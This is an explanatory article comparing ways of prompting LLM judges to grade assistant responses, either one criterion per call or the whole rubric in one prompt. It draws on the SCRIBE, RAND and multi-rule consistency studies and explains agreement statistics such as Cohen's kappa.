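# Step-by-step rubric prompts for LLM judges: grading assistant responses one criterion at a time

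## What an LLM judge is and how its grades are checked

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade the output of a model, usually a different one. The judge receives a user's question, an assistant's response and a description of what a good response looks like. It returns a grade, such as a number, a preference between two responses, or a YES or NO. Researchers mostly use judges to measure how good a model's answers are, but also to filter training data.

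A criterion is one quality that the judge grades, such as relevance, correctness or actionability (whether the response gives the reader something concrete to do). A rubric is the set of criteria and their definitions. A verdict is the judge's final answer on a criterion, and the pass rate is the share of responses that get a YES.

### Why string matching fails on open-ended answers

If a question has one short right answer, a program can grade the model's answer without a judge by comparing it with the key, character by character. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that this method can fail when phrasing or formatting varies, so that "four" is marked wrong where the key has "4".

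Open-ended questions have no answer key. *SCRIBE* (Fawzi, Swamy and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Swiss university EPFL, describes a system for answering students' questions about feedback reports on online courses. In one example, a student asks how to improve. One model gives advice based on the student's own behaviour, and another gives general guidance on effective learning. Both replies are sound, and two sound replies to the same question may share hardly any sentences.

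The older way around this was to count the words and word sequences that a text shares with a reference text, usually one written by a person. BLEU and ROUGE, two metrics from the early 2000s, work this way. But "The exam is on Tuesday" and "The exam is not on Tuesday" share five words and contradict each other, while a good paraphrase may share almost none with the original. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared automatic metrics on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. ROUGE-L, a variant of ROUGE, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.165 with the human ratings (1 means that two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated). BERTScore, which compares learned representations of words, scored 0.225. The paper's own method, G-Eval, which prompts GPT-4 to do the grading, reached 0.514.

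In the other influential paper of that year, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-turn questions for chatbots, on topics from travel writing to algebra. They had GPT-4 and 58 human graders, mostly graduate students, vote on which of two chatbots answered better. GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of votes, and the humans agreed with one another on 81%. Those figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 contradicted itself; including them lowers the figures to 66% and 63%. Neither group was the first to use a model as a grader, but later work took much of its method from these two papers.

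### What goes into a judge prompt

A judge prompt is ordinary text. It contains the question, the response, any reference material, the criterion or criteria, and an output format.

Zheng and colleagues used a short default prompt to grade single answers. They instructed the model to act as an impartial judge and consider the answer's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model then had to give a brief explanation, followed by a rating from 1 to 10 in double square brackets so that a script could extract it. The question and answer are at the end of the prompt, under labels. The prompt doesn't define any of the six factors, so the meaning of "depth" and its weight relative to accuracy depend on the judge.

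The G-Eval prompt contains an instruction to rate a summary "on one metric", a definition of that metric, numbered steps, and a blank for the score. When the metric is coherence, for example, the summary should build from sentence to sentence into a body of information about a topic and not be a heap of related facts. The steps are to read the article and find its main points, compare the summary with them, and assign a score.

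Reference material matters most when the judge might not know the right answer or might be misled by a wrong one. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten math questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments under the default prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference answer. GPT-4 had written that reference answer itself, before it saw the answers it was to grade. In other settings the reference might be a textbook passage, a clinical guideline or, for the student above, the feedback report.

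Many prompts also ask for a chain-of-thought, which is reasoning the judge writes before its verdict. A language model produces text from left to right, so the reasoning can affect the verdict only if it comes first. Somewhat confusingly, Liu and colleagues use the same term for the list of numbered steps, which the model writes once for each criterion and which then goes into the prompt for every summary. Their form asks only for scores, so the judge writes no reasoning about the individual summary it is grading.

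The output format has consequences too. Liu and colleagues noticed that on a scale from 1 to 5 a judge often gives nearly everything the same score, such as 3, and returns whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals. This produces a lot of ties. Their remedy was to weight each possible score $s_i$ by the probability $p(s_i)$ that the model assigns to it:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i$$

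If each score is weighted by its probability, a judge that puts 60% on a 3 and 40% on a 4 gives a grade of 3.4 instead of 3. GPT-4 did not expose these probabilities at the time, so G-Eval sampled 20 scores for each item and used their frequencies. A YES or NO format gives up these gradations. The judge no longer has to choose between a 3 and a 4, but its grade depends heavily on where the prompt draws the line between YES and NO.

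### One response or two, one score or several

Evaluators can ask a judge to grade one response alone or to choose the better of two. Comparison picks up small differences that separate scores may miss, and Zheng and colleagues expected its results to shift less when the judge model changes. But comparing every pair gets expensive as models are added, since six models make 15 pairs and twenty make 190. Judges also sometimes change their choice when the order of the responses is swapped, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same response won both times.

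The larger drawback is that a comparison only ranks responses, so one of two bad answers still wins. Often there is no second response to compare with. Medical studies usually grade one response at a time. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) counted 42 of 49 studies that did so and 7 that compared pairs. A YES or NO on a criterion also grades a single response.

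The judge may also return one overall score, using a holistic rubric, or a score for each criterion, using an analytic rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) take these terms from educational measurement in *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework. MT-Bench used holistic scores, which combined accuracy, relevance and creativity. Zheng and colleagues listed this among its limitations and suggested that later work score them separately. A developer who learns that a chatbot passes on relevance in 95% of cases but on correctness in 60% knows to work on correctness, which an overall score of 6 out of 10 wouldn't show.

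Separate scores are useful only if the judge grades each criterion independently. The halo effect, in which a grader's impression of one quality raises or lowers the grades for others, makes this harder. For example, a teacher may give a neatly written essay extra marks for its argument. If a judge gives responses higher correctness grades because they are fluent, its correctness and fluency grades partly measure the same thing.

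In whole-rubric grading, the judge gets all the criteria in one call and may return either a single score or a verdict on each criterion. In separate grading, each call includes only one criterion. Grading 60 responses on five criteria therefore takes 60 calls with whole-rubric grading and 300 with separate grading.

### How evaluators check the grades

The use of LLM judges has grown quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46% did, more than the 43% that used human evaluation. In healthcare alone, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026 that used one.

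Only 16% of the 2025 papers that Yang and colleagues looked at tested the judge against human graders. In such a test, people grade a sample of the same responses, and the evaluator compares their verdicts with the judge's. For numerical scores, the comparison is usually a correlation. For YES and NO verdicts, it is Cohen's kappa or the share of responses on which the judge and the human graders agree.

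The trouble with the plain agreement rate is that it can be high for no good reason. Suppose a human grader says YES on 48 of 60 responses. A judge that answered YES every time, whatever the response, would agree with that grader on 80% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader gives a YES. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The judge that always gives a YES has a kappa of 0, because its observed and chance agreement are both 0.80.

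Suppose a more useful judge grades the same number of responses, 60, which is also how many Fawzi and colleagues had two researchers label by hand. The judge and a human both give YES to 45 responses and NO to 9. Of the other six, three get YES only from the judge and three only from the human. The judge and the human agree on 54 of 60, so $p_o$ is 0.90. Each gives YES to 48 responses, or 80%. If they gave verdicts at those rates but without regard to the responses, both would give YES with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would give NO with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. So $p_e$ is 0.68, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

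Suppose instead that they both say YES on 27 and both say NO on 27, with the same six disagreements. Agreement is still 90%, but each now says YES half the time, so $p_e$ drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80. The table also includes a more extreme case where almost everything passes.

| Both YES | Both NO | Disagreements | Pass rate | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
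| 27 | 27 | 6 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 45 | 9 | 6 | 80% | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 54 | 0 | 6 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

To see why a lopsided pass rate lowers kappa, it helps to rewrite the formula in terms of disagreement:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1 - p_o}{1 - p_e}$$

The fraction is the disagreement that occurred divided by the disagreement expected by chance. At a pass rate of 50%, chance would produce 30 disagreements in 60 responses, so six is a good result. At 80% it would produce about 19. At 95% it would produce fewer than six, because two graders who nearly always say YES rarely differ. The same six disagreements then look worse than guessing. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case with high agreement and a negative kappa.

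Whether this is a defect is disputed. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* objects that two graders may say YES to most cases because they correctly recognise that most cases deserve it, and kappa cannot account for this. The objection is fair, but in the bottom row of the table the judge and human never agree on a NO. The sample therefore contains no evidence that the judge can recognise a bad response, and a low kappa is a reasonable warning. It is sensible to report the agreement rate, kappa and the pass rate together.

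Published results show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch found that a Gemini judge matched the reference labels for factual accuracy 87.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.642. From these figures, chance alone would have given about 64% agreement. When they had two judges grade the output of AI research tools, the judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53.

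Researchers disagree about how to get trustworthy grades from an LLM judge. Rao and Callison-Burch grade each criterion in a separate call to reduce the risk that the judge will conflate different qualities. Dev and colleagues recommend putting the whole rubric into one prompt, because this reduced grading error the most, and most consistently, on their four benchmarks, while breaking the rubric into smaller criteria did worse. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) doubt that the grades measure what they are supposed to, since a judge's score for fluency may partly reflect relevance, and the human grades used to check the judge have problems of their own.

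## The case for a separate step-by-step prompt for each criterion

Evaluators who favour separate grading want each verdict to cover only one criterion. They give the judge the response, that criterion's definition and a few steps for applying it, and leave out the other criteria.

### Asking one thing at a time

Suppose the criteria are relevance and correctness, and a response is on topic but contains a false claim. A judge with both definitions in its prompt has to lower the correctness score for that claim without also lowering the relevance score. A judge that grades only relevance still has the claim in its input, but it has no instruction to penalize false claims.

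*Rubricon* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics with language models, defines a well-formed criterion as one that tests a single requirement, has an explicit pass condition, and makes sense without any other criterion or verdict. "Accurate and helpful" tests two requirements, so there is no right verdict for a response that meets only one. "Adds detail beyond what criterion 2 requires" depends on another criterion, so a judge that sees only this one couldn't grade it. Separate grading requires well-formed criteria, although an evaluator can also put them in one shared prompt.

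There is some direct evidence that judge models grade better when each call covers only one criterion. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two judge models grade answers to medical and scientific questions, using criteria specific to each question. Each judge graded the criteria both in separate calls and all in a single call. The single call was less accurate in seven of eight combinations of judge, subject and answering model. When the researchers sent the same request five times, the single call's verdicts also agreed with one another less often in seven of the eight combinations.

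Seeing the whole list mostly harmed the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, which became more lenient, passing more responses that deserved to pass and more that didn't. Its pass rate rose most for criteria at the beginning and in the middle of the list, so the verdict on a criterion depended partly on its position. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less. Both are small models by the standards of late 2026, and the effect may be smaller still in the judges most evaluators would choose. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the majority vote of three stronger models, since no humans labelled the answers.

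The halo effect is the other reason for narrow questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) made one call per criterion its main method because of this effect, citing research on human raters that goes back to 1920 and newer studies of LLM judges. Its main conclusions held when the same judges graded whole rubrics, but those conclusions were about whether cheap classifiers can replace LLM judges, so they don't settle which way of grading is more accurate.

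Separate grading needs more calls, but the bill grows more slowly than the number of calls. Every call repeats the question, the response and the reference material, and many providers cache recently processed text and charge less when it is sent again. Rao and Callison-Burch rely on this caching in Autorubric. It usually works only when the prompts begin identically, so to get the discount, the shared material should come first and the criterion last.

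### Finding the failure and checking the verdict

Learning Commons' *Introduction* to a set of judges for AI-written comments on school writing argues that a single quality score is misleading. A comment can be warm but generic, or accurate but far too long for a twelve-year-old to act on. The set therefore has five yes/no judges, which check whether a comment addresses what the student wrote, is right about the need for revision, gives a manageable amount of feedback, leaves the thinking to the student, and has a suitable tone. A polite, accurate, short comment that gives the student the finished sentence would pass four of these and average 80%, even though the one failure may matter most for a teaching tool.

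Separate verdicts also let a developer see which criteria a response failed and work on those. Rao and Callison-Burch had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, write peer reviews of ten scientific papers from a vague one-line instruction. Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded the reviews on ten yes/no criteria, then used the list of failures to rewrite the instruction. The average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, close to the 0.82 that Llama reached with an expert's instructions. Gemini also graded the reviews written from its own new instruction, which may have inflated the score. When another model graded newly written reviews, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.74. The experiment didn't test a rewrite guided by an overall score alone, so it shows that separate verdicts are useful for improving an instruction, but not how much they add.

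The same separation helps when the judge itself is at fault. One of the criteria in Autorubric's chatbot test was response length, and the judge matched the reference labels on 81% of responses. That sounds adequate. But the judge found 70% of the responses labelled too brief and only 14% of those labelled too wordy. An overall quality score would have buried this completely, and even the 81% conceals it until someone compares the verdicts label by label. (A language model had written both the conversations and the labels, so the figures describe a fairly artificial test.)

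*AI Evals*, hamel.dev's guide for engineers, recommends that product teams write tests that each check one behaviour. If a test needs an LLM judge, a trusted expert should label 100 to 200 examples of that failure. The team can put some of these in the prompt, uses a larger share to refine it, and holds back 40 to 45% for one final check. Five criteria can therefore need 500 to 1,000 human labels, although the expert can label the same response for all five. Labelling is by far the most demanding part of doing this properly, well ahead of running the extra calls.

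Separate prompts let the evaluator repair one judge without disturbing the others. If the judge's verdicts on actionability differ from the expert's, the evaluator rewrites that definition and reruns only that prompt, and the relevance verdicts stay the same. In a shared prompt, a new sentence about actionability could shift the verdicts on every other criterion, so the evaluator would have to recheck them all. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes a good test for whether a definition is ready: two experts, working independently, should reach the same pass or fail verdict. If they don't, the reason is easier to find when they were judging only one criterion.

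### SCRIBE's assistant and its judge

Fawzi and colleagues published all the prompts for their judge and the rubric their human graders used. The assistant answers questions from students taking open online courses in subjects such as digital signal processing and African cities. Another system wrote the students' feedback reports from records of each student's behaviour, such as video views and quiz results, and from a prediction of whether the student would pass.

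The assistant has no built-in knowledge of the course or the student. It is given the report and a set of tools, small programs it can call for information. One searches the textbook, one finds the topics that a given week builds on, and one calculates how many points the student still needs. A fourth returns the behaviours that mattered most to the prediction for a given student and week. The assistant writes its reasoning, calls a tool, reads the output, and then either calls another tool or answers.

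Two good answers to the same question may use different tools, so Fawzi and colleagues couldn't grade against a list of correct tool calls. They instead chose five criteria: relevance, actionability, tool relevance (whether the assistant picked suitable tools), spelling and grammar, and correctness. The judge was GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed, so a current judge might well give different pass rates on the same answers.

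### The shared template

All five criteria use one template. It begins with the judge's role, which is to impartially evaluate one named criterion of an AI assistant's response to a student's question about a feedback report.

The materials come next in the prompt, but the printed template has only one slot for them, which holds descriptions of the available tools. According to the main text of the paper, GPT-4.1 also received the feedback report, the student's question, and the assistant's whole reasoning trace, with every tool call and its output. The judge needs the trace because it can't tell from the answer alone whether a statement about a student's week came from the data or was made up.

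The judge then works through five steps:

1. Restate the student's question in its own words.
2. Summarise the assistant's response.
3. Summarise the arguments that the assistant passed to its tools, such as a week number or the name of a topic.
4. Reason step by step about the criterion, using the definition.
5. Decide YES or NO and justify the decision from that reasoning.

The first three steps have the judge write down the facts of the case before it evaluates anything. The third is the least obvious and probably improves correctness the most, because a wrong or missing argument is easy to overlook in a long trace.

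Two slots follow the general steps. One defines the criterion and describes what counts as a YES and what counts as a NO. The other expands on step 4 of the general list with reasoning steps specific to that criterion, from two for spelling and grammar to six for correctness. The template ends with an instruction to evaluate only this criterion and a line for the final decision.

Since only the criterion's name and the contents of the two slots change, the general instructions can't be the reason an assistant passes more often on one criterion than on another. The uniform template does create some wasted work, because even the spelling judge has to summarise tool arguments, which have nothing to do with spelling.

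### How the prompts divide the work

Every judge receives the same trace, so a relevance judge's input includes any evidence that the answer is wrong. Fawzi and colleagues address this with exclusion instructions, sentences specifying which faults the judge should ignore when grading a given criterion.

| Criterion | What earns a YES | What the judge must leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | An on-topic attempt to answer the question | Accuracy, choice of tool |
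| Actionability | Directions that the student can follow | Correctness, usefulness, choice of tool |
| Tool relevance | At least one tool suited to the question | Tool arguments, tool output, quality of use |
| Spelling and grammar | No errors that seriously hinder reading | Nothing stated |
| Correctness | Claims that the tools or the report support | Choice of tool, completeness |

The relevance prompt is the most lenient of the longer ones. The judge identifies what the student is asking, then checks whether the response engages with the question and stays on topic, even where information is limited. Extra background is acceptable. A response that lacks exact details because the tools didn't return them still gets a YES if it tries to answer. Vague or generic advice that doesn't address the question gets a NO. The prompt ends with a reminder not to penalise inaccurate content, because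 the correctness prompt covers that.

For tool relevance, the judge works out what kind of information the question requires, then which of the available tools could supply it, and only then looks at which tools the assistant chose. The second step covers all the available tools so that the judge can notice a better one that the assistant passed over. The prompt also names two tools that assistants might misuse. One ranks a student's behaviours by importance, and the other explains the labels for those behaviours. If a student asks for help understanding a topic and the assistant uses only these two tools, the verdict is NO, even if the answer sounds plausible.

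Under this definition, the assistant doesn't have to choose the best tool, but it fails if a "clearly better" one was available. Two careful graders could easily disagree about whether another tool was clearly better or only slightly better.

The judge grades spelling and grammar in two steps, first looking for major errors and then deciding whether they seriously affect readability or clarity. Minor errors are acceptable. The human graders' rubric was worded more strictly, asking for an understandable response without grammatical mistakes.

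Some of the exclusions complement each other. For example, the tool relevance judge must ignore a wrong week number in a tool call, while the correctness judge must look for one, so the assistant gets one NO for the mistake instead of two. Putting both rules in a single prompt would be awkward, because the same judge would have to ignore the week number for one verdict and check it for the next.

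In other places the division leaves gaps. The correctness judge must not consider completeness, and no other judge grades it, because a partly detailed answer is enough to pass on relevance. The actionability judge must not consider usefulness, which also has no prompt of its own. An accurate, on-topic answer to only half of a two-part question could therefore get five YES verdicts. Anyone who writes exclusion instructions should check that another criterion covers each excluded fault, or explicitly decide not to grade it.

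The relevance judge may also not follow an instruction to exclude accuracy. By the time it applies the definition, it has read the inaccurate claim and summarised the tool arguments. Giving it only the question and the answer would more reliably keep accuracy out of the relevance verdict.

### One answer, five verdicts

An invented case shows how the prompts work together. A student asks, "How can I improve?" The assistant calls the tool that ranks behaviours for week 4, and the tool returns that the student started the quiz late and skipped most of the videos. The feedback report doesn't mention week 5. The assistant answers: "In weeks 4 and 5 you started the quizzes late and skipped most of the videos. Watch each week's videos by Wednesday and take the quiz the next day."

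The relevance judge gives this a YES because the student asked how to improve and the answer is about that. Relevance doesn't depend on whether the statement about week 5 is true.

It also gets a YES on actionability, because the student knows what to do and when to do it. (The actionability prompt has a special rule for purely informational questions, but this question asks for advice.)

The verdict on tool relevance is again YES, because the question is about the student's own performance and the tool ranks the student's behaviours. The assistant should have called the tool a second time, for week 5, but that concerns how well it used the tool, which this judge must ignore. Spelling and grammar are fine.

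The correctness judge compares the answer's claims with the evidence. In step 3, it recorded that the assistant requested only week 4, but the answer describes weeks 4 and 5. Nothing in the tool output or the report supports the claim about week 5, so the verdict is NO. Fawzi and colleagues gave their human graders almost the same example of a response that goes beyond the data.

Even if the student did start the week 5 quiz late, the verdict would still be NO, because the assistant had no way of knowing that.

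A single score of seven out of ten for this answer could mean dull advice, clumsy wording or an invented fact. The five verdicts show that the problem is an unsupported claim, and the judge's written reasoning should point to week 5. The developer can then instruct the assistant to call the tool for every week it discusses.

The single NO would also have kept this answer out of SCRIBE's training data. Fawzi and colleagues used the judge to filter examples generated by GPT-4o, and kept only those that got a YES on every criterion. If they had averaged the criteria instead, this answer would have scored 80% and passed.

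### What the separate grades revealed

SCRIBE aimed to make small models, which a school could run on its own computers, answer as well as large ones. Fawzi and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 7,000 generated questions with reasoning, tool calls and answers. They tested the models on 192 questions about three courses that appeared in the training data, and on another 192 about a course that didn't.

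The results are odds ratios. The odds of a YES are the number of YES verdicts for every NO, so a model that passes 80 times out of 100 has odds of 4 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise those odds to 6 to 1, a pass rate of about 86%. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the first model in the comparison did worse. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05).

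| Criterion | Fine-tuned vs original, familiar courses | Fine-tuned vs original, new course | Fine-tuned 8B vs Llama 70B, familiar courses | Fine-tuned 8B vs Llama 70B, new course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.49* | 1.54* | 1.40 | 1.06 |
| Actionability | 1.68* | 1.53* | 1.78* | 0.67 |
| Tool relevance | 1.45* | 1.48* | 0.52* | 0.40* |
| Correctness | 1.11 | 1.14 | 0.74 | 0.39* |

Fine-tuning improved relevance, actionability and tool relevance on both sets of questions. Correctness barely moved, and the small differences could easily be chance.

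The comparison with the much larger Llama-3.3 70B is more mixed. On familiar courses, the fine-tuned 8B models gave actionable advice more often but chose suitable tools less often. On the new course, they lost their lead in actionability and were clearly behind on correctness. An overall score could have hidden these differences, which matter to a school that wants to add a course.

Fawzi and colleagues say correctness stayed flat because the original models already performed well and had little room to improve. The pass rates for one of the models, ToolACE-8B, suggest this isn't the whole explanation. Before fine-tuning, it passed on correctness 81.8% of the time and on relevance 83.3%. Relevance had slightly less room to improve but still rose by eight points, while correctness rose by one. Perhaps the models learned from the training examples to sound like a helpful adviser more readily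 than to stay within the evidence, but the experiment can't confirm that.

Another reason for caution about the gains is that GPT-4.1 both selected the fine-tuned models' training examples and graded the models, on nearly the same criteria. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect the particular kind of advice GPT-4.1 rates highly. But it also filtered the examples for correctness, and correctness didn't improve, so the training can't simply have taught the models to score higher on every criterion.

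The pass rates for ToolACE-8B also show how much information an average can leave out. The last column comes from a further test in which the researchers gave the fine-tuned model a web search tool that was not part of its training. The averages in the bottom row are calculated from the paper's figures and do not appear in the paper.

| Criterion | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with web search |
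|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 83.3% | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| Actionability | 70.8% | 84.9% | 72.4% |
| Tool relevance | 64.1% | 67.7% | 74.0% |
| Correctness | 81.8% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Average | 75.0% | 81.8% | 76.6% |

Adding web search to the fine-tuned model lowered its average score almost to that of the original model. Fawzi and colleagues describe a slight drop across metrics, but the model's choice of tools improved by six points while actionability fell by more than twelve. The version with web search picks better tools than the original model but makes more unsupported claims, so the two need different fixes despite their similar averages.

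Spelling and grammar is missing from both tables because every model got a perfect score on it. The definition allows minor errors, and current language models rarely make major ones, so the criterion couldn't separate a good assistant from a bad one. Including it in the average would have raised every model's score and narrowed the gaps between them. For example, the fine-tuned ToolACE-8B's lead over the original would have shrunk from 6.8 points on four criteria to 5.4 on five.

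A smaller test at the University of Idaho had the same result. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton wrote a step-by-step prompt for each of nine criteria and had a judge grade four models' explanations on five-point scales. All four models averaged 5.00 on relevance. When Overton added lines telling the judge to be harsh but fair, one model's coherence score dropped from 4.86 to 3.63, but relevance stayed at 5.00 for three models and fell to 4.99 for the fourth. The separate grades made it easy to see that relevance scores didn't help distinguish the models and that a harsher tone wouldn't change that. The evaluator can drop such a criterion or rewrite its definition so that some responses fail.

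## The case for grading the whole rubric in one prompt

Grading the whole rubric at once takes less work than grading each criterion separately, since there is one prompt to write and maintain instead of five. A better argument is that criteria help define one another. The relevance criterion alone doesn't settle whether a false but on-topic claim counts against the response, which is why SCRIBE's relevance prompt needs an exclusion instruction. If the prompt also lists correctness, it is clear that false claims belong under that criterion.

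Only testing can show whether judges use the list this way. The strongest evidence for grading in a single prompt is the RAND report that Dev and colleagues published in April 2026.

### RAND's comparison of five methods

Dev and colleagues started from what they call the single rubric. The experts' own rubric, the task and the response go into one prompt, and the judge returns one score. They compared this with four more elaborate methods:

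- a language model rewrites the rubric in more detail before the judge uses it
- the judge checks a list of required items, one per call, and a program adds up the results
- a language model breaks the rubric down into weighted criteria and subcriteria
- DSPy, an optimisation program, searches for prompt wording that lowers the error

The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, their mini versions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They graded four sets of material that experts had already scored: 235 argumentative essays by pupils, 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests, 48 answers to specialised biology questions, and 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier.

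The measure is normalised mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score as a fraction of the scale's length:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\text{judge}_i - \text{expert}_i|}{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}}$$

The replies to harmful requests, for example, are scored from 0 to 3, so an error of 0.1 means the judge is off by 0.3 points on average.

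Dev and colleagues tried the weighted criteria on the essays and the harmful requests. The single rubric had the lower error in all ten comparisons.

| Judge | Harmful requests, single rubric | Harmful requests, weighted criteria | Essays, single rubric | Essays, weighted criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.134 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.128 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.119 | 0.155 |
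| GPT-4o mini | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.129 | 0.167 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.136 | 0.180 |

The single rubric was much more accurate on the harmful requests. GPT-4.1 was off by about 0.3 points with it and 0.7 with the weighted criteria. On the essays, GPT-4.1 did equally well either way, but the other four judges did somewhat worse with the weighted criteria.

### What else differed between the methods

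Dev and colleagues lead with a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points. Their baselines were weaker judge models that also had the whole rubric in one prompt, so the figure mostly shows the benefit of a better model and doesn't compare one prompt with several. The comparisons within one model, as in the table above, are more relevant, but they have problems too.

One caveat is where the weighted criteria came from. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote them, and an optimiser then fitted the weights to 85 synthetic responses, which GPT-4.1 had written and o4-mini had scored. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fit the synthetic responses too closely and didn't carry over to real ones. The rewritten rubric changed the experts' wording without splitting the grade into parts, yet it raised GPT-4.1's error on the harmful requests from 0.098 to 0.436, a far worse result than with the weighted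 criteria. A machine rewrite can evidently make a rubric much worse without splitting it, so the poor result for the weighted criteria may have little to do with splitting.

The expert labels also favour the single rubric. Each expert gave an essay one overall grade from 1 to 6, and a judge that gives one overall grade is doing the same task. A judge with weighted criteria has to reconstruct that overall impression from its parts, using the same weights for every essay. The experts didn't grade the parts, so a judge gets no credit for grading each one correctly. Splitting suits the harmful requests even less. Three people marked whether the chatbot had gone along with the request, and the score is the sum of their marks, which doesn't correspond to three criteria with three subcriteria each.

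Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models because they cost more and their output is harder to reproduce. The five judges they used are also well behind the models of late 2026. Newer judges might handle a long rubric better, which would strengthen the case for one prompt, or they might answer narrow questions about single criteria better.

The item-by-item method is the closest of the five to separate grading, since each call checks one required item and returns 0 or 1. Dev and colleagues got mixed results when they used it on the biology answers and the DNA orders.

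| Judge | Biology, single rubric | Biology, one item per call | DNA orders, single rubric | DNA orders, one item per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

On the biology answers, the three smaller judges did better with one item per call, and the two larger ones did slightly worse. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku's difference was large, and with just 48 answers, the others could easily be due to chance. The judges also became much more similar, with errors ranging from 0.136 to 0.155 with one item per call, compared with 0.120 to 0.263 with the single rubric. Splitting the list seems to have removed most of the disadvantage of using a weak judge. The biology rubrics list up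 to 22 required items, and Dev and colleagues think small models struggle with that many in one prompt.

On the DNA orders, the single rubric did better with every judge, although the confidence intervals overlap. The score there reflects how well the agent carried out an order, which may be easier to assess by following the whole order in one reading than by answering a series of isolated questions. The rubric isn't public, so this explanation is a guess.

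In RAND's *Simpler Is Better*, Dev and colleagues advise evaluators to use the single rubric by default, but to consider grading one item per call for small models or long lists, and to check that method against the single rubric. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants one overall score and has a rubric that experts wrote for that purpose. It doesn't settle whether a judge grades relevance more accurately when its prompt also includes the other criteria.

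### How other rules change a verdict

In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a judge's verdict on one rule changes when the prompt includes other rules. They simplified OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, into 57 short rules. Six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, then decided whether an assistant had broken these rules in 500 exchanges with users. The researchers ran each judge both with one rule per call and with all 57 rules in one prompt, repeating every call five times.

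A "yes" in this study means that the response broke the rule, so it corresponds to a NO in a prompt like SCRIBE's. The measure codes "yes" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. A response that breaks any one rule also breaks the set, so the verdict $Y_C$ on the full set $C$ should equal the highest of the separate verdicts $Y_{c_i}$ on the individual rules:

$$Y_C(s) = \max_{c_i \in C} Y_{c_i}(s)$$

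The inconsistency rate is the share of exchanges $s$ for which the two sides differ. For example, an exchange counts as inconsistent if the judge finds a violation of rule 12 when given only that rule, but not when given all 57 rules.

The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10 to 30% of exchanges when given two randomly chosen rules, and on 40 to 80% when given all 57. They were mostly more lenient when they graded a rule alongside others. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the full set, and almost all of those rates were lower.

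When Liao and colleagues required a verdict on every rule in the same reply, the overall verdict matched those verdicts almost perfectly. The disagreement was with the verdicts from the separate calls, so the judges must have applied the individual rules differently rather than added up the verdicts badly.

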